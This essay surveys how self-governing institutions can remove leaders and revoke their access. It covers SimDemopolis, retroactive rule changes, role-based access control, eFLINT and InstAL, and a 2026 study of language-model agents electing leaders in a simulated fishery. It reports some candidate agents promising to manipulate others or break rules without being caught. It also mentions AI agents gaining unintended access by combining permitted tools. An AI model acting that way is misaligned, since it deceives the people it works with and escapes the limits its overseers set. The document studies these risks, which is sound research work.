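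Another solution is to avoid the gap. The German parliament can vote a chancellor out only by electing a successor. The ballot for head works the same way, since declaring Ben the winner removes Ana. The drawback is that Ana stays if a majority wants a new head but can't agree on one.

A badly written disqualification rule can leave a power permanently unusable. In *When Do Rule Changes Count-as Legal Rule Changes?*, King, Dignum and Jonker describe a government of two agents, Ada and Bertrand, who can change a rule if they both vote for the change and neither is a criminal. They vote for a rule that classifies anyone found guilty of a crime as a criminal. A court then finds Bertrand guilty. When the two vote to repeal the rule, the repeal fails because Bertrand's new status has removed their joint power to change rules. No other agent has that power, so the rule can never be repealed.

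### Basic democracy and SimDemopolis

These rules assume that members will vote, serve as officers and complain when something goes wrong. In *Demopolis*, the political scientist Josiah Ober considers why people would accept such burdens. He imagines a community whose residents want security and prosperity without a tyrant. They govern themselves, directly and through representatives, and accept the burdens because they benefit from the arrangement. Ober calls this "basic democracy". Pitt describes it as a system of rules for decision-making and public action that comes before liberal concerns such as justice and rights, and is separate from them.

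The citizens of Demopolis first found their community, then agree on three basic rules, and only then make everyday laws. One basic rule requires participation in government, another governs how the citizens legislate, and a third entrenches certain rules, protecting them from ordinary change.

Pitt and Ober (2018), in *Democracy by Design*, turned the thought experiment into a simulation, SimDemopolis, whose design and results Pitt and Mertzani later summarised. Agents belong to a social network and repeatedly play a public-good game. In its standard form, each of n agents has one unit of a resource and contributes some part of it, r, to a common pool. Agent i then receives:

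`u_i = (a/n) × (r_1 + … + r_n) + b × (1 − r_i), where a > b and a/n < b`

The first part is an equal share of the pool, which grows with what everyone contributes. The second part is the value of what agent i kept. Suppose there are four agents, with a = 2 and b = 1. If all four contribute everything, each receives 2, and if none contributes, each receives 1. But an agent that keeps its unit while the other three contribute theirs receives 2.5, so every agent has an incentive to keep its unit.

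The agents sometimes also apply higher-level rules, such as those for allocating roles. Of the three basic rules, participation is meant to guard against oligarchy (rule by a few), legislation against autocracy, and entrenchment against the tyranny of a majority. Pitt and Mertzani expect these kinds of decline unless something prevents them. They draw on Robert Michels's "iron law of oligarchy", the claim that even democratic organisations tend to fall under the control of a few members who run them in their own interest.

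### Agents that refuse office or refuse to leave it

Ober's participation rule gives all citizens a duty to share in making, judging and enforcing the rules. SimDemopolis interprets this as a duty to share equally. It uses the Gini index to measure how evenly agents have held the roles. The index is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one member of a large group has everything. Agents apply the participation rule by forming opinions and voting. Pitt and Mertzani tried the rule in a fully connected network and in two sparser ones, and describe the results as "quasi-stable".

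Agents can exploit the rule in two ways. Some refuse to accept a role and leave governing to others, so if enough refuse, a few end up in charge by default. Others accept a role and then refuse to resign, deliberately creating an oligarchy. Pitt and Mertzani address both with a "minor claims" procedure, comparable to a small-claims court. They compared how long agents stayed in their roles in ten runs without the procedure and ten with it, and report that it resolved the violations. They also found that denser networks had mixed effects, because better-connected agents have more opportunities to misbehave but other agents are more likely to notice.

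The two kinds of refusal call for different remedies. An agent can refuse to resign only where its term ends by resignation. If the rules end every term after, say, twenty rounds, the agent loses the office whether it agrees or not, although it may still have the passwords. This is regimentation, since the refusal has no official effect. No similar rule can deal with an agent that avoids work. An institution can appoint an agent without its consent, as courts do with jurors, but the appointment will not make the agent do the job. The institution has to rely on enforcement for that, and it needs the minor claims procedure more here than against agents that refuse to leave office.

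### An agent that reappoints itself

Pitt and Mertzani also tested an agent that controls the system of appointments and so doesn't need to break it up. This agent, the best-connected in the network, holds the role of director, reassigns that role to itself, and gives the other roles to members of its social circle. They conclude that the participation rule alone "cannot prevent it, nor cure it".

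A rule that requires a director to appoint somebody else can't prevent it from appointing itself, because the rule imposes a duty but doesn't change the director's power. The self-appointment would break the rule and still be valid. A fixed term doesn't help either if the director can begin another term as soon as one ends. To stop this, the designer would have to change the power, for example by making self-appointment invalid or by choosing directors by lot.

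The index behind the rule can also mislead if it counts the turns each agent has served but not the roles it held. In a group of four, one agent could be director for twenty rounds while the others held minor posts. All four would have served twenty turns, so the index would be 0, although one agent had made every important decision. A director that knew about the index could keep its score low by giving the others minor posts. Pitt, Mertzani and Ober (2025), in *Self-governing systems*, warn about this general problem, citing Goodhart's law that a measure loses its meaning once it becomes a target.

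Removing the director depends on agents outside its circle. Each may know only that it has not held a role lately, which could be bad luck, so they need to be well enough connected to discover the pattern. In earlier work that Pitt, Mertzani and Ober describe, agents exchanged opinions over a social network until they reached a collective judgement on how fairly an institution treated them. A shared judgement changes nothing if the only officers who can act on it are the director's friends. The excluded agents also need the power to start a removal themselves, and must think it worth using. Pitt and Mertzani link the case to one of their eight design principles, which calls for education in the benefits of cooperation.

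Pitt says the SimDemopolis experiments show how basic democracy can mitigate the risks of oligarchy, autocracy and majority tyranny. Some risk remains, since this director got around one of the three basic rules without abolishing it.

### When a representative has reason to comply

Pitt and Mertzani examine the people's side of removal with a small game. The people, or *demos*, delegate authority to a representative, who then either violates the terms or complies. The people observe the choice and decide whether to revoke the authority. In each pair of payoffs, the representative's comes first:

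| | The people revoke | The people do not revoke |
|---|---|---|
| The representative violates | 0, 1 | 5, 0 |
| The representative complies | −3, −3 | 1, 2 |

Backward induction solves the game by starting with the last decision:

1. After a violation, the people get 1 if they revoke and 0 if they don't, so they revoke.
2. After compliance, they get −3 if they revoke and 2 if they don't, so they leave the representative in office.
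3. The representative can foresee both responses. Violating will bring it 0 and complying will bring it 1, so it complies.

The representative keeps its office, and the people never have to use their power to remove it. If they lacked that power, the representative would compare 5 with 1 and violate. An institution may therefore depend heavily on its removal procedure even if nobody has ever removed a leader.

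The threat of removal works only if the people would carry it out. They gain just 1 by revoking after a violation, so if the time and disruption of a removal vote outweighed that gain, they would do better to tolerate the violation. The representative would know this and violate, so a leader's compliance depends partly on removal being easy.

Detection also matters. Suppose the people notice a violation, and respond to it, with probability q. Violating is then worth `5 × (1 − q)` to the representative on average, while complying is worth 1, so the representative does better by violating whenever q is below 0.8. It will violate even if it expects to lose office after three violations in four. In the accompanying simulation, Pitt and Mertzani track the representative's probability of violating and the inequality of the citizens' payoffs. Inequality is a plausible warning sign, since every member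 can observe its own payoff even if it can't see the representative's decisions.

Removal can also be too easy, because a representative that expects to lose office however it behaves has no reason to behave well. If the people revoke a complying representative's authority with probability w, complying has an average payoff of `1 − 4w`. Violating, followed by certain removal, has a payoff of 0, so the representative does better by violating once w exceeds one quarter. Revoking without cause would harm the people's own interests, but it might not harm those of a faction among them.

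The game assumes that the representative can't change the rules of revocation. Pitt and Mertzani show how a limit on power can fail, using a law from an invented "Republic of Absurdistan". The law lets a minister make regulations but forbids the minister to raise taxes, make retrospective provisions or create certain crimes. It also lets the minister do anything an act of parliament could do, including modifying the same law. A minister could therefore use one regulation to delete the prohibitions and another to raise taxes.

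As a defence, Pitt and Mertzani make the rules for enacting and repealing laws immutable. They take the distinction between mutable and immutable rules from Nomic, a game by Peter Suber in which players take turns proposing changes to the rules. Under Nomic's original rules, players can change an immutable rule only after voting unanimously to make it mutable. A rule about removing the head should be immutable, so that the head can't change it alone.

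### Removal by a majority against a minority

Members who can vote to remove a leader may also be able to vote to remove one another. In their "MalDemopolis" experiment, Pitt and Mertzani study what happens when agents can change citizenship by vote, like any ordinary rule. All the agents want to avoid tyranny, but each belongs to one of two opposed types, A and B. They first play a game over a "partial good", and then an "elimination" game in which they can lose their citizenship.

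| Quorum | Share of wins when A and B are equal | Share of wins when A has 51% and B has 49% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 51% and 49% | 90% and 10% |
| 66% | 52% and 48% | 95% and 5% |

When the groups were equal, each won about half the time. Shifting their sizes by one percentage point reduced B's share of wins from nearly half to a tenth or less. A higher quorum didn't protect the minority and may have slightly hurt it. If the quorum is the share of citizens who must take part in a vote, a plausible reason is that a larger turnout leaves less to chance, so the slightly larger group wins more reliably.

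Agents that lose an ordinary policy vote can try again later, but a vote on citizenship may take away the losers' right to vote and so increase the majority's share of the electorate. A head with 51% support could keep its office without breaking any election rule by encouraging its supporters to expel the rest, leaving an electorate that does not want to replace it.

Pitt and Mertzani recommend separating questions about partial goods from questions about citizenship. Under Nomic's unanimity rule, for example, a 51% majority could not make citizenship mutable without the agreement of those it wanted to exclude. The institution then could not expel a member merely because a majority wanted to, but it could still expel one for repeated offences under a fixed procedure with an appeal.

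Entrenching the rule leaves open who should have been a citizen. Pitt, Mertzani and Ober call this a boundary problem, because the people who define citizenship are those who at some moment declared themselves citizens. A group that excluded a minority at its founding could use the same immutable rule to protect that exclusion. Pitt et al. hold that a self-governing system needs limits on what a majority can choose, and they regard deliberation and compromise between groups as further protection against majority tyranny.

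### What happens to a removed leader's decisions

After removing a leader, the members must decide whether the leader's earlier decisions remain valid. They could end the leader's powers from the day of the vote or declare that the leader lost them earlier. The second option is attractive if the leader gained office by fraud, but it can have surprising consequences.

King and colleagues work through these with a monarch and a parliament that can both change rules retroactively. Their system keeps a separate timeline for each version of the rules. A retroactive change starts a new version, in which the program replays the recorded events from the beginning:

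1. At time 1, parliament enacts a rule that anyone who builds a fence must paint it white.
2. At time 2, somebody builds a fence and so has a duty to paint it.
3. At time 3, the monarch repeals the rule with effect from time 1. In the new version, the duty never arose.
4. At time 4, parliament removes the monarch's power to repeal rules, with effect from time 0. When the program replays the events, the monarch has no power at time 3, so the repeal fails and the duty to paint the fence returns.

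The fence builder has done nothing since time 2, but has gained, lost and regained a duty because two authorities disagreed.

Suppose Ana became head at time 8 through a false declaration. It appointed Dev as monitor, Dev reported Cleo for taking too much water, and Ana imposed a sanction on Cleo. Ana also allocated 30 units to Ben, who took them. If the members remove Ana at time 20, effective immediately, all these acts stand. If they backdate the removal to time 8, Dev was never monitor and Cleo has no offence or sanction, which may be what the members want. But Ben no longer has an allocation. The 30 units are still gone, because taking water is a brute fact, and Ben now appears to have taken them without authority.

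A condition on retroactive change can protect Ben. In another case, King and colleagues borrow a principle from the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids punishing people for conduct that was lawful at the time. A change takes effect only if it doesn't give anyone a past duty that they didn't have before. However, this condition can block one part of a decision and let another through. In their example, a government tries to replace a narrow tax rule with an older, broader one that would make a British resident with a business in Jersey liable for past tax. The program checks the repeal and the replacement separately, so it accepts the repeal, which harms nobody, and blocks the replacement, leaving no tax rule. Members who remove a leader retroactively and install another in the same decision should make the two changes depend on each other. Otherwise, only the removal may take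 effect.

Some retroactive changes would invalidate themselves. King and colleagues describe a parliament that votes at time 1 to abolish its power to repeal rules, with effect from time 0. If the vote succeeded, parliament would have had no power to hold it. Their system resolves the paradox by giving the vote no effect. The same reasoning applies if Ana appointed the returning officer who later declared Ana's removal. Cancelling everything Ana did since time 8 would cancel the officer's appointment, and with it the removal. This is another reason the head should not appoint the officer who runs a vote on the head's removal.

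If the members instead end Ana's powers from the time of the vote and annul only particular decisions, they can cancel Cleo's sanction without making Ben an offender.

### The cost of frequent votes

The Megabike study suggests why voting on a leader in every round could be dangerous for the members, even if easy removal keeps leaders honest. Scott and colleagues state that riders who choose a leader also need a procedure for deselecting it, in case it takes advantage of its position. But the riders must also choose targets, share rewards, admit and exclude members, check one another's effort and respond to emergencies, while a threat pursues them and every move uses energy.

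Scott and colleagues estimate that the agents may have to deliberate `i × j × k` times over i iterations of the game, with j rounds in each iteration and k occasions for deliberation in each round. The simulations had 100 iterations of 100 rounds, so six kinds of decision in each round would require 60,000 deliberations. If the riders instead negotiate a set of rules once per iteration, they need only 100 negotiations.

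They write the agreed rules as inequalities that a program can check quickly. Such a rule could also govern removal. Let u be the number of valid demands that the leader has left unmet in the past ten rounds. The riders could agree at the start that the leader stays in office only while:

`u − 3 ≤ 0`

The program would remove a leader that left a fourth demand unmet, without a vote. Scott and colleagues would run the checks on the server, where an agent could not misreport the result for its own benefit. However, a leader that met every demand but always served its friends first would pass this test. A sensible compromise is to remove a leader automatically for failures that a program can count, and keep votes for those that require judgement.

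The count shows that agreed rules save work, but not that they lead to equally good decisions. Scott and colleagues planned to compare the decisions in a future experiment by checking whether more agents left their bikes or were expelled when rules replaced deliberation.

An experiment tested whether agents benefit from being able to adjust a rule. The rule set how far away a reward could be for the riders to consider it. Agents could propose extending the distance by 5% when they ran low on energy, and reducing it when they had plenty. With 2.5 rewards per agent, agents survived for about 80 rounds if they could change the rule and about 40 if they couldn't. With no rewards, they survived for about 20 rounds either way, because changing the distance couldn't help them find any. A threshold for removing leaders might also need adjustment, for example during a drought in which no leader could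 meet every demand. But a failing leader has a strong interest in relaxing the threshold, so someone else should have the power to adjust it.

Emergencies are the hardest case. Scott and colleagues let riders switch to centralised decisions when a threat approaches, but warn that the group could get stuck under an autocrat after the threat has passed or turned out not to exist. If emergency powers expired after a fixed number of rounds, those who wanted to extend them would have to call a vote.

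Pitt, Mertzani and Ober take a similar position on systems in which people and AI agents govern together. They accept that a group may need to change its form of government in a crisis, as long as enforceable guardrails prevent leaders from accumulating power, abusing it or refusing to give it up. They also hold that any member must be able to revoke its consent and leave, but this helps only members that have somewhere else to go.

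They treat an AI system as an agent but not a person, at least for now, and note that automatic termination for breaking rules would not affect it as it would a person. On that view, an institution can reasonably remove a software head as soon as it misses a third deadline, but should give a human head a chance to explain. They worry more that people managed by a software supervisor may come to regard it as more intelligent than themselves and stop questioning its decisions. A right to remove it would then be of little use to those people.

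## When official power and actual access come apart

A vote that removes Ana as head changes an institutional fact, but she still knows the password to the pumps. In *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026) propose a way for designers to find such mismatches between power and ability before a system runs. Their example is a broker who sells goods for someone else.

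An owner entrusts goods to a broker, who can sell them until the owner ends the mandate. If the broker becomes insolvent, a creditor can put the broker into bankruptcy and then seize the goods. Marino and colleagues simplify the law by assuming that bankruptcy ends the broker's mandate and makes the goods part of the broker's estate. The case is loosely based on a real dispute over a Star Wars Lego collection. The owner had left it with a franchise that later changed hands, and alleged that the Lego was never returned or paid for.

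### Tokens for abilities, a list for powers

The model keeps two records. The first is a Petri net, a kind of diagram that engineers have long used for workflows, and it tracks what agents are able to do. Its "places" hold tokens, which stand for resources or conditions, and its "transitions" stand for acts. An agent can perform an act if the designer has assigned the act to that agent and every place that feeds the act holds enough tokens. The act then changes the number of tokens in each place p:

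`new tokens in p = old tokens in p − tokens the act takes from p + tokens the act puts into p`

The broker can sell only when there are tokens for the goods, an active mandate and the owner's instruction to sell. A sale removes the goods token without replacing it, so the broker can't sell the same goods twice. The sale requires the mandate token but doesn't use it up, which has the same effect as taking the token and putting it back.

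The second record is a list of the powers and duties that agents hold. It starts with the owner's powers to instruct the broker and to end the mandate, the broker's power to sell, and the creditor's power to put the broker into bankruptcy. Each act then changes the list:

| Act | Agent able to perform it | Added to the list | Removed from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | owner | broker's duty to sell | owner's power to instruct |
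| Sell | broker | nothing | broker's duty to sell |
| End the mandate | owner | nothing | broker's power to sell, owner's power to end the mandate |
| Bankrupt | creditor | creditor's power to seize | broker's power to sell, creditor's power to bankrupt |
| Seize | creditor | nothing | creditor's power to seize |

The list never blocks an act. If the tokens are in place, an agent can act even without the power. Marino and colleagues prove that no change to the rules for the list affects what agents can do.

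### Groundedness, legitimacy and alignment

Two tests compare the records. Let M be the current tokens and I the current list. The letter φ stands for either a power or a duty, which covers one or more acts:

`grounded: if agent a holds φ in I, then φ covers some act t that is assigned to a and realisable from M`
`legitimate: if agent a can perform act t at M, then a holds a power in I that covers t`

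An act is realisable if some sequence of acts can lead from the current state to a state where the tokens it needs are in place. At the start, for example, the broker has the power to sell but can't sell yet because the owner hasn't given an instruction. The power is still grounded because the owner may give one later. Legitimacy concerns only what agents can do now.

A state is aligned if it passes both tests, and a design is aligned if every state the agents can reach is aligned. The number of states to check is finite when each place can hold at most a fixed number of tokens and the possible powers and duties are finite.

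Legitimacy has a narrow meaning here because the model contains powers and duties but no permissions. The priest in Makinson's example, who had the power to marry a couple but not the permission, would pass the model's test for legitimacy.

### Three failures in the broker's case

Suppose the owner tells the broker to sell, and the broker does. The goods token is now gone, so no further sale is possible, but no rule removes the broker's power to sell. That power stays on the list until the owner ends the mandate or the creditor puts the broker into bankruptcy. Marino and colleagues call this an ungrounded power. It does little direct harm, but it could mislead anyone who uses the list to find out who still has goods to sell.

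The second failure is more serious. If the creditor puts the broker into bankruptcy after the owner's instruction but before a sale, the broker loses its power to sell. It keeps the ability, now an illegitimate one, because the tokens for the goods, the mandate and the instruction remain. The published rules also don't remove the broker's duty to sell, so it has a duty to do something it no longer has the power to do.

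If the creditor then seizes the goods, the broker can no longer sell anything but still has the duty. This duty is ungrounded, and a program that checked only whether the broker had met its duties would wrongly treat the broker as a defaulter. The same happens under the published rules if the owner gives the instruction and then ends the mandate.

Each of these states can arise without anyone breaking a rule. They result from the order in which three independent agents act, so a designer who considered each act separately could miss them. Marino and colleagues see similar risks in systems of AI agents. They say an agent could gain access its designers never intended by combining tools it is allowed to use, and they cite an OpenAI incident of July 2026 involving the Hugging Face platform. An agent could also receive a task without a connection to the tools it needs, leaving it with an ungrounded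 duty.

### Repairing the model

A designer can repair each failure by removing the unsupported item or by supplying what it lacks. Marino and colleagues accept only removals, unless there is an independent reason to add something. For example, giving the bankrupt broker a new power to sell would make its ability legitimate, but would defeat the purpose of the rule that took the power away. The designer can remove an outdated power or duty by changing the rules for the list, but has to change the net to remove a leftover ability, because the rules can't block an act.

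In Marino and colleagues' repaired version, selling, ending the mandate and bankruptcy each use up the mandate token, and the owner can give an instruction only while the token exists. Each also removes the starting powers and the duty to sell from the list, though bankruptcy still gives the creditor the power to seize. Every reachable state is then aligned. They also require that a sale, a termination and a seizure all remain possible, because a system in which nobody could do anything would pass both tests.

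The repair has a drawback that the paper does not discuss. Because there is only one mandate token, the broker can no longer go bankrupt after a sale. In the original model it could, as a real broker might before handing over the money. The repaired model is therefore aligned partly because it leaves out a case that owners have good reason to worry about.

Marino and colleagues also acknowledge that the model does not separately determine whether an act without power achieves its official effect. If the bankrupt broker sells the goods, the model uses up the goods token and removes the duty to sell, just as it would for a valid sale. It shows that the broker lacked power, but not whether the buyer now owns the goods. The model also assumes a single list that is correct for everyone, which in practice computers on a network may not have. Marino and colleagues made the repair by hand and leave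 efficient checking and automatic repair to future work.

### A deposed head that keeps the password

The same distinctions apply when a group removes its leader, though this is an application of the model, not a result in the paper. Suppose a reservoir's valve releases water to anyone who enters a password, and only Ana, the current head, knows it. The head has the power and the duty to release each member's share. The members then vote to replace Ana with Ben.

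The vote correctly transfers Ana's powers and duties as head to Ben on the list, but it doesn't change the net. Ana can still open the valve, although that ability is now illegitimate. Ben now has a duty to release water but can't do so. If Ben has no way of getting the password, its power and duty are both ungrounded.

However, if Ana can hand over the password, Ben's power and duty count as grounded, even if Ana never intends to. Marino and colleagues note that groundedness means only that an agent might be able to act in future, not that it can ensure it will be able to. For a handover, a designer needs a stricter test, such as whether the new head can get access without the old one's cooperation.

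One way to estimate how much practical control a former head could keep is the Shapley–Shubik index, which measures how often an agent's arrival makes a group able to finish a task. Marino, van Binsbergen and colleagues applied it to workflows in an earlier study, *Exploring Measures of Agentic Power for Organisational Workflow Structures*. In one three-step task, all three agents could perform the first two steps, but only one could perform the last. That agent scored 1 and the others scored 0. Ana would also score 1 for releasing water, both before and after the vote, because only she has the password.

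The institution could tie access to the role, check an agent's power each time it acts, or treat acts done without that power as void.

### Tying access to the role

Role-based access control is the usual way to tie access to a role. In *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001), administrators assign permissions to roles and roles to users. When a user changes jobs, an administrator replaces the old role with the new one without revoking each permission separately. *Role Based Access Control*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as the predominant model for advanced access control and dates its formalisation to 1992.

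If the valve accepted a login from whoever held the role of head, replacing Ana with Ben in that role would both remove her leftover access and give him the access he lacks.

The change may not affect a session that is already open. Users of such a system activate some or all of their roles in each session. If Ana logged in before the vote and the system checks roles only at login, she can keep using the valve. A US defence security guide addresses a similar problem by requiring an application to ensure that users keep no rights or access after it deletes their authorisation or role (ATO Pathways, *SRG-APP-000400*). In the test that STIG Viewer (2025) reproduces, the tester creates an account, uses the application, deletes the account while its sessions are still active and checks that those sessions end.

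Time limits provide a weaker safeguard. NIST's guidelines limit both the total length of a session and how long it can be inactive. A software agent that sends a request every second would never reach the inactivity limit, so only the overall limit would stop it. The trade site NHIMG warns in *Real-time Session Deprovisioning* that API tokens, which programs use in place of passwords, and delegated workflows can also remain active too long. Ana might therefore have to lose both its own login and any access it had given to helper programs.

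Tying access to the role gives the administrator of the roles a lot of power. An administrator's mistaken or dishonest entry could lock out a properly elected head, and a head that administered its own account could refuse to give up access. Ferraiolo and colleagues include a rule that can prevent one user from holding conflicting roles. The designer specifies a set of roles and a number n, and no user can hold n or more roles from the set. With the set {head, administrator} and n = 2, no agent could hold both roles. The same rule for {monitor, gatekeeper} would stop the head in the simulated commons from appointing one agent to both offices.

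*Allowed, or enabled, that is the question*, by Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich, observes that computer systems generally treat permission to do something as the power to do it, as when a MySQL database grants a user a privilege. The paper contrasts this with canon law, under which former priests keep their sacramental powers but may not use them. An ordinary access system, like AMELI, couldn't record a sacrament performed by a former priest as both valid and forbidden.

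### Checking power at each act

A system can instead check the agent's power whenever it tries to act. The access-control standard XACML separates the component that decides whether to allow an action from the one that enforces the decision, so an administrator can change the policy without rewriting the rest of the system. Van Binsbergen and colleagues have used eFLINT, a language for writing laws, contracts and other policies as programs, to make these decisions. If such a program checked that the sender was currently head before the valve opened, Ana could no longer use her old session to open it. The program could also let Ben open the valve, provided it could identify him reliably.

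Each check takes time. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller, 2025) reports timings for eFLINT on the 1,543 lines of rules of a Dutch data exchange. The faster of two implementations took 0.4 seconds with no acts or other statements to process, and 3.7 seconds with 49. The slower one took 15 to 19 seconds on the three test cases that contained statements.

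These times are for whole scenarios, not single decisions. However, the faster implementation can't yet process acts one at a time, so a live system has to track the current state itself and call the program again for each new act. A delay of a few seconds would hardly matter for an irrigation gate but would be far too long for the fish auction, where the price can fall after 200 milliseconds.

The designer also has to decide what the valve does when it can't reach the program. If it stays shut, a network fault cuts off everyone's water. If it opens, Ana may only have to cause a fault to get water. She could also avoid the check if the valve had a manual handle, just as sellers could avoid the auction's governors by dealing with buyers on the quay.

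### Treating acts without power as void

When an act affects only institutional facts, the institution can simply refuse to recognise it. InstAL, a language for specifying institutions, works this way. Padget, Elakehal and colleagues (2016), in *InstAL*, separate external events, which the institution observes, from the institutional events that they bring about. A "generates" rule connects the two, and further rules determine which facts the institutional event starts or ends. InstAL's *Guide* illustrates this with a request for tenders, abbreviated RFT, in which companies submit bids for a contract:

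`submitBid(Agent, Bid, RFT) generates intSubmitBid(Agent, Bid, RFT) if roleOf(Agent, bidder)`
`intSubmissionDue(RFT) terminates pow(intSubmitBid(Agent, Bid, RFT))`

The first rule counts sending a bid as submitting it if the sender is a bidder. When the deadline arrives, the second rule removes the power to submit bids. A company can still send a bid the next day, but the bid has no effect on the institution. If an event lacks permission, however, InstAL generates a violation. The guide also requires permission for an event to count, though a note in the same passage marks this condition as needing revision.

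InstAL has no special notation for roles, and Padget and colleagues concede that changing an agent's powers when it gains or loses a role is cumbersome without extra machinery. In the tender example, every agent that is a bidder when the authority publishes its request gains the power to register, but an agent that becomes a bidder later does not. The Event Calculus rule for appointing a monitor avoids this problem because the power depends on the appointer's current role.

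In eFLINT, a physical act such as raising a hand "syncs with" an institutional act such as placing a bid, so raising a hand also places a bid, and the bid's conditions and effects apply. In one example, a watch has a minimum price of 100 and bids rise in steps of 20. After five raised hands, the auctioneer ends the bidding and the last bidder has a duty to pay 180.

The two languages differ in how they treat an act without power. Since its third version, eFLINT has by default let an institutional act take effect even when its conditions are not met, and recorded a violation. Only the auctioneer is supposed to open the bidding on an item, but if a waiter did it, the item would still go on display. A designer who wants the waiter's act to have no effect can add a condition to the effect itself:

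`Creates display(object) When auctioneer(actor)`

The choice matters if Ana appoints Dev as monitor after losing office. The appointment has no effect under a suitable InstAL rule, but under eFLINT's default Dev becomes monitor and the program records a violation by Ana. eFLINT's result may be preferable while some members haven't heard about the vote, but as a permanent rule it would make Ana's removal almost meaningless.

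Treating the act as void shifts the loss to anyone who relied on it. Someone who bought goods from the bankrupt broker would have paid without becoming the owner, and might have had no way of knowing that the broker had lost its power. If the institution kept an up-to-date public record of powers, buyers could check it before paying.

The institution also can't cancel a physical effect, such as water leaving the reservoir. An institution that manages both water and appointments therefore needs a lock or a live check on the valve, even if it treats every appointment by a former head as void. It should also cut off Ana's access by the time it announces the result of the vote, so that Ana can't empty the reservoir before losing access.

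## Language-model agents that elect leaders and vote to expel

Cutting off a former head's access is useful only if the members have first voted to remove the head. In the simulated commons and in SimDemopolis, agents voted according to decision rules their designers programmed. In two 2026 experiments, both set in the same simulated fishery, language models voted instead. In one, the agents elected a leader every month, and in the other, they wrote laws, some of which expelled members.

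### The GovSim fishery

GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, presents language models with a common-pool resource. Each agent plays a fisherman on a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Every month, each agent privately decides how much to catch. The remaining fish reproduce, and the agents discuss what to do next. If the lake holds 90 tons and the agents catch 30, the remaining 60 could double to 120, but the lake's capacity limits them to 100.

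The largest equal catch that lets the lake refill is:

`share = (S × ρ − M) / (k × ρ), or 0 if this is negative`

Here S is the current stock, ρ is the factor by which the fish multiply, M is the lake's capacity and k is the number of agents. If eight agents fish a full lake and the stock doubles each month, each can take 6.25 tons.

### Electing a leader every month

Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, added leaders and elections to this fishery. Their version, AgentElect, compares three conditions:

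- With no leader, all the agents are ordinary fishermen.
- With a fixed leader, one agent leads for the whole run.
- With an elected leader, four candidates each write a policy every month, and the other agents vote. The candidate with the most votes wins, and a random draw breaks ties.

The researchers gave each leader or candidate one of four attitudes to other agents' gains. An altruistic agent will give up its own catch for others, while a prosocial agent wants everyone to do well. An individualistic agent cares only about its own catch, and a competitive agent also wants the others to do worse. Some groups had one candidate of each type, and others had two prosocial or two individualistic candidates.

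Most groups had eight agents and could last up to six months. They ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, all models from 2024 or 2025. Groups of 20 were also tested with GPT-4.1. In half of the 640 runs, the agents were told to be honest, and in the other half they were allowed to conceal their reasoning or manipulate information. The growth factor varied at random between 1 and 3, so nobody could calculate the safe catch in advance.

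Faulkner and colleagues report that elected leadership raised the total catch by 55.4% and survival time by 128.6% compared with having no leader. Compared with fixed leaders, the gains were 16.7% and 35.5%. The detailed results suggest smaller gains over leaderless groups, about 43% for the catch and 58% for survival time in a simple average across the eight combinations of model, group size and honesty instruction.

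The benefit also varied between models. These are the average survival times and total catches in the runs that told agents to be honest:

| Model and group size | No leader | Fixed leader, all types | Fixed prosocial leader | Elected leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 8 agents | 1.9 months, 118 tons | 3.8 months, 167 tons | 5.8 months, 221 tons | 4.5 months, 179 tons |
| GPT-4.1, 8 agents | 3.5 months, 153 tons | 3.9 months, 151 tons | 6.0 months, 173 tons | 5.4 months, 178 tons |
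| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8 agents | 5.9 months, 114 tons | 4.6 months, 190 tons | 6.0 months, 224 tons | 5.7 months, 213 tons |
| GPT-4.1, 20 agents | 1.0 month, 100 tons | 3.4 months, 131 tons | 6.0 months, 173 tons | 5.6 months, 161 tons |

Leaderless groups running on Gemini 2.5 Flash lasted almost the full six months but caught far less than the lake could supply. Groups on the same model that elected a leader caught more fish but didn't last longer. Elections also didn't help groups of eight GPT-4.1 agents survive when the agents were free to deceive one another. Those groups lasted 3.3 months with an elected leader and 3.4 months without one.

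Fixed leaders did worse than elected ones on average, largely because a quarter of them were competitive. Groups with a competitive fixed leader nearly always emptied the lake in the first month, but in all eight combinations, groups with a prosocial fixed leader lasted longer than groups with elections. A designer who knew which agent was prosocial would therefore have done better to appoint it permanently. Faulkner and colleagues point out that a designer often won't know this, and that elections reduce the risk of being stuck with a bad leader.

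The experiment does not isolate the effect of voting. Groups with elections included four candidates with special attitudes, who kept fishing even if they lost, while leaderless groups had no such agents. In GPT-4o groups with one candidate of each type, the competitive candidate took about 11.5 tons a month and the prosocial one 4.7. Measuring the effect of the vote itself would have required groups with the same four candidates and a leader chosen at random.

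### Which candidates won

Voters strongly preferred the altruistic and prosocial candidates. In a group of eight with one candidate of each type, these two together won between three and four of the four votes each month. Competitive candidates often received no votes. Individualistic candidates did better with Gemini 2.5 Flash, particularly when agents were allowed to deceive.

The choice was often easy because selfish candidates revealed their aims. One individualistic candidate listed "Maximize Personal Gain" as its first principle of sustainable fishing and promised elsewhere in its policy to manipulate the other fishermen. A similar candidate, though allowed to deceive, still announced that it would look for ways to break the rules without getting caught. Voters cited these statements when explaining their choices. The elections therefore show that the models reject openly selfish candidates,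 but they are weak evidence that the models could detect a selfish candidate that proposed a generous policy.

### What the elected leader can do

Every agent receives the winner's policy in its instructions before fishing. After the catch, only the leader sees the true figures for each agent and for the remaining stock. The leader then writes a report and opens the discussion. The figures become available in later months, so rivals can expose a false report.

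The leader cannot control what anyone catches. In one discussion, an altruistic leader called Julia proposed a quota of 4.1 tons per agent. Jack, who had caught 20 tons the month before, asked for 6. Julia raised the quota to 5 tons and then to 5.5, which another agent accepted. Jack could have taken 20 tons again the next month without losing any of his catch. Several candidates' policies promised fines or suspensions for overfishing, but the simulation provides no way to impose them.

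In AgentElect, voters have the institutional power to make a candidate the leader and its policy the group's official policy for the month. The leader can issue the official report and open the discussion, which an ordinary member cannot do. These powers don't extend to the catch. An agent that exceeds the quota has the same official status as one that keeps to it, whereas in the commons that Pitt and colleagues specified, a member that takes more than its allocation can be sanctioned. The leader can therefore influence fishing by setting an agenda, but has no institutional power over the resource.

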